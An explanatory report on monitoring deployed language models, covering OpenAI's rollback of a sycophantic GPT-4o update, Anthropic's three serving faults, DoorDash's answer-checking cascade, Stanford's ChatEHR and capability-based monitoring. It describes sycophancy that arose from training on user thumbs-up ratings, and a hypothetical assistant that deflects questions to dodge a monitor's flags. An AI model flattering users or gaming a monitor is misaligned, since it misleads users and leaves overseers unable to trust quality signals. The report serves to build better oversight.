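OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. The user trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and usage patterns. A thumbs-up doesn't show whether the user liked an answer because it helped or because it agreed with her.

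OpenAI finished the release on Friday, 25 April. Staff watched early usage, user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday they had concluded that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI doesn't say which signal was decisive, so it's unclear whether automatic monitoring or user complaints revealed the problem.

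A test with paired questions could plausibly have caught the problem before release, although this is an inference and OpenAI reports no such test. Staff would ask each version the same question twice, once neutrally and once with a mistaken opinion from the user. If the shop's assistant answers "30 days" to the neutral question but "90 days" to a customer who insists on 90, software can detect the change without knowing the correct limit. Staff would treat an increase in these reversals from one version to the next as a warning.

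Paired questions would not catch a model that encourages someone's anger without changing any facts. An LLM judge might, even if it is too inaccurate to block individual answers. On mistaken suggestions in AutoMonitor-Bench, DeepSeek-V3 had 67% recall and a 21% false alarm rate. A judge with those rates would flag 23.3% of answers if 5% were sycophantic, and 27.9% if 15% were. Chance would very rarely produce a gap that large between two samples of 5,000 conversations. This comparison assumes that the judge is equally accurate on both versions of the model.

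Average sentiment would have been a less reliable signal. Flattery scores as positive, but a reply that joins in with a user's anger may score as negative, so the two could partly cancel out.

### Degraded answers from Claude

In August and early September 2025, three faults caused Anthropic's Claude models to give worse answers to some users. The faults were in the systems that run the models, not in the models' training. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives these details:

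| Fault | Began | Effect | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software sent requests to the wrong type of server | 5 August | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Some servers had a faulty configuration | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | Opus 4 and 4.1 for four days, Sonnet 4 for nine |
| A code change exposed a bug in a compiler, which translates code into instructions for chips | Late August | The most probable token sometimes disappeared from the options | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5, possible for Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

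Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish the first complaints from normal variation in feedback. By late August the complaints were frequent and persistent enough for the company to start investigating. Its usual checks included benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and initial releases to small groups. They missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final result may not detect it.

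Anthropic was not continuously testing answer quality on its live systems, and it had no clear way to link complaints to recent changes. On 29 August, a routine change to how requests were distributed sent many more of them to the wrong servers. Complaints rose sharply that day, but staff didn't immediately connect them to the change. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported.

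The complaints were confusing because a user whose first request went to the wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too, while other users noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident log, reported that the company had found the causes and deployed a fix for each.

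This delay matches a wider pattern. The most common complaint in the review by Naveed and colleagues, reported in 31 sources, is that it is hard to find which part of a system caused a problem.

A different monitor could plausibly have revealed each fault, though this too is inference. The stray characters would have been easiest to catch, because a simple rule could flag Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions, except where the user had asked for them. Such a rule needs no reference answer and very little compute. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its release process.

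To detect the compiler bug, software could record how often a model outputs its most probable token. A sudden drop after an update would suggest a fault in token selection. The software would have to use the probabilities from before the faulty step, because that step might remove the most probable token. It would also have to run on live traffic, because the bug appeared only with certain model settings and numbers of requests processed together.

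The server fault would have been hard to see in an overall average. Suppose the same fault at the shop raised the error rate among affected answers from 1% to 11%. If it affected 0.8% of the 100,000 daily answers, it would cause 80 extra errors. A monitor with 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate would then flag 5.92% of answers instead of 5.85%, a change too small to notice. If the fault affected 16% of answers all day, the monitor would flag about 7.2%, which is above the control chart's limit of 6.45%.

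Separating the results by server type would reveal the problem much sooner. The monitor would flag about 115 of the 800 affected answers, compared with 47 of 800 normal ones. The shop could do this with its existing monitor if it recorded which server produced each answer.

### DoorDash's support assistant

DoorDash, a delivery company, uses a language model to answer support questions from its drivers, whom it calls Dashers. In *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe a monitor that checks each answer before the driver sees it. They first tried a more sophisticated model for this, but it was too slow and expensive, so they built a cascade.

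The first stage measures how similar in meaning the answer is to successive sections of the relevant help articles. If no section is similar enough, a language model reads the answer, the articles and the conversation. It checks whether the articles support the answer and whether the answer fits the conversation and complies with company policy. If an answer fails, the assistant can try again or pass the driver to a human agent.

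Jia and colleagues report that this system reduced hallucinations by 90% and potentially severe compliance problems by 99%. These are DoorDash's own figures, and the company doesn't explain how it measured them. A 90% reduction could mean a fall from 10% of answers to 1%, or from 1% to 0.1%. The system's value also depends on how many good answers it blocks, but DoorDash says only that a high level of automation remains.

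Like other similarity checks, the first stage will probably pass an answer with one wrong number, so the answer never reaches the language model. The design is better suited to catching answers that are unrelated or only partly related to DoorDash's articles, which was the company's main worry.

DoorDash also reviews conversations after they happen. Staff began by reading thousands of transcripts and identified five things to monitor:

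- whether the search found the right article
- whether the answer was accurate
- grammar and language
- consistency with the conversation
- relevance to the driver's request

An LLM judge first answers open-ended questions about the conversations. Staff then turn recurring problems into narrower questions or rules for continued monitoring, and a human team reads a random sample of transcripts to check the automatic results. This order is sensible because staff can discover unexpected kinds of error before they settle on the judge's categories.

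Dropbox's *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* describes a similar routine. Every few weeks, staff labelled a sample of outputs and compared their labels with the judge's. When the labels diverged, they updated the judge's instructions or model. Staff also reviewed 5% to 10% of the test suite by hand for each release. They used the manual labels both to tune the judge and to measure its agreement with people. Using the same examples for both would inflate the measured agreement.

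Checks like these are new work for companies whose older chatbots gave only prepared answers. Yelp's *The Evolution of Support* (2026) describes replacing a chatbot that used a menu or matched each question to a fixed set of phrases. The old chatbot often failed to find an answer, but staff could approve every answer in advance. The new one searches Yelp's internal knowledge base and uses an outside supplier's language model to write its answers, so staff can approve the knowledge base's articles in advance but not each answer.

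### Doctors' disagreements at Stanford

Clinicians at Stanford Health Care can use a system called ChatEHR to ask a language model questions about a patient's medical records. It also supports more specific tasks, such as identifying patients who might benefit from seeing a specialist. Timothy Keyes, a data scientist there, said in a 2025 talk that more than 4,000 clinicians had started using it.

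For specialist referrals, the model reads the patient's notes, recommends for or against an appointment and cites evidence from the notes. A clinician accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the software records the decision. If clinicians start to reject recommendations more often, the data science team investigates. The cause might be a change in how clinicians write notes, or instructions that need revision.

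This gives the hospital an expert's verdict on each recommendation as part of normal work, which the shop lacks. But the verdict isn't fully independent, because the clinician sees the model's argument first. Persuasive but wrong recommendations could lower the disagreement rate, as could clinicians who are busy or have come to trust the system too much.

The hospital's test sets avoid that problem. To build one, clinicians read the notes of, in Keyes's example, 100 patients and decide on each referral without seeing a model's answer. The hospital reruns the tests when a supplier releases a new model or plans to withdraw an old one. Giving clinicians a few of the same cases with the model's recommendation attached would show how far it influences them, though Keyes doesn't describe such a test.

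The hospital also checks for hallucinations, which Keyes defines as claims about a patient that nothing in the chart supports. Its software checks each claim separately, as some groundedness checkers do, against the clinical notes from the relevant period. In the August 2025 report, GPT-4o mini had a much higher hallucination rate than the other two models compared, and the team recommended replacing it.

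The monitor clearly led to a decision here, but Keyes gave no numerical rates in the talk. The team compared models across several uses, so the kinds of question each model received could explain some of the difference. The checker could also make more errors on one model's writing style. Having a clinician review a few hundred claims from each model would help to rule out that second explanation.

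### Monitoring by capability

A hospital may use one language model for dozens of tasks, each with too few errors to reveal a pattern. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose capability-based monitoring, which groups tasks by the ability they depend on, such as summarising or translating.

Older medical models usually perform one task, such as predicting sepsis, and developers train them on data from particular groups of patients. Hospitals expect these models to become less accurate as the patient population changes, so they monitor each one separately. A general language model was not trained specifically for any of the hospital's tasks, and it may fail at several of them for the same reason.

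Kellogg and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical hospital that uses a model to summarise hospital stays, write notes from appointments and prepare discharge instructions. The model occasionally leaves out information in each task. When staff combine the reports, they find that this happens when the input is too long. They add a step that shortens the input, which fixes the problem in all three tasks.

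Combining counts across tasks makes a shared fault easier to detect. Suppose three tasks normally have 10 omissions each per week, and a shared fault raises each count to 15. A single task's count varies by about 3 from week to week by chance, so a rise of 5 is unremarkable. The combined count normally varies by about 5.5, so a rise from 30 to 45 is much less likely to be chance.

Combining the counts can also hide a fault. If omissions in discharge instructions alone doubled from 10 to 20, the rise would stand out in that task's own count, but the combined count would rise only from 30 to 40, which is less than two standard deviations. Hospitals would therefore do better to keep both separate and combined counts, and Kellogg and colleagues expect that very risky tasks will still need separate monitoring.

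They suggest that automatic measures and LLM judges screen outputs frequently and that people review the flagged ones. They also want hospitals that use the same models to share what they learn without sharing patient data. This is a proposal without measured results. Its usefulness depends partly on whether tasks with the same label fail together, which hospitals could test by comparing past errors.

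### When a score becomes a target

OpenAI monitored user ratings and, for the GPT-4o update, also used them as an additional reward signal in reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model writes several responses, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Training therefore reinforces anything that raises the score, including features unrelated to quality.

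OpenAI believes that the ratings, together with other changes in the update, weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It couldn't say how much of the problem came from the ratings alone.

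User ratings are still useful. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But once a model is trained to earn thumbs-up ratings, a rise in them is weaker evidence that its answers have improved, because it may have learned to please users instead.

The same thing can happen without any training. Suppose the shop rewrites its assistant's instructions to reduce how many answers the monitor flags. The assistant now replies to 20,000 of the day's 100,000 questions with "Please contact our staff", which the monitor never flags. Flags fall by 18%, from 5,850 to about 4,770, but wrong answers fall by only 10%, from 1,000 to 900, and 20,000 customers receive no answer.

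Choosing the best of many versions can also make chance differences look like improvements. If staff tried ten equally good sets of instructions on separate random samples of 1,000 answers, they would expect about 58 flags for each. By chance, the best set would typically have only about 47, an apparent improvement of nearly 20%. Testing that set on new answers would correct for this, but it would not reveal whether the set had fewer flags because the monitor missed its faults. The monitor would miss the same kinds of faults in the new answers.

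Fixed tests can become targets too. DoorDash tests its assistant whenever staff change its instructions, and blocks any version that fails. It adds newly discovered problems to the tests, which stops old errors from returning. But passing is little evidence of how the assistant will handle situations the tests don't cover. ByteByteGo's *How DoorDash Built a Testing System to Evaluate LLMs*, a second-hand account, reports that changes to reduce hallucinations in one situation risked causing new ones in another.

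The most direct protection is to keep some evidence out of the optimisation. The shop could have staff grade a random sample of answers for accuracy and usefulness, and never use those grades to choose instructions or train the model. If the monitor's score improved while the staff grades stayed the same, the shop would know that the answers weren't getting better. Naveed and colleagues recommend a similar comparison for any indirect measure, using both flagged and unflagged cases.

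Staff also need the authority to act on that evidence. At OpenAI, some testers noticed that the updated model felt wrong, but the company gave more weight to the favourable ratings. It has since said it will block a release over behaviour problems even when the user trials look good.
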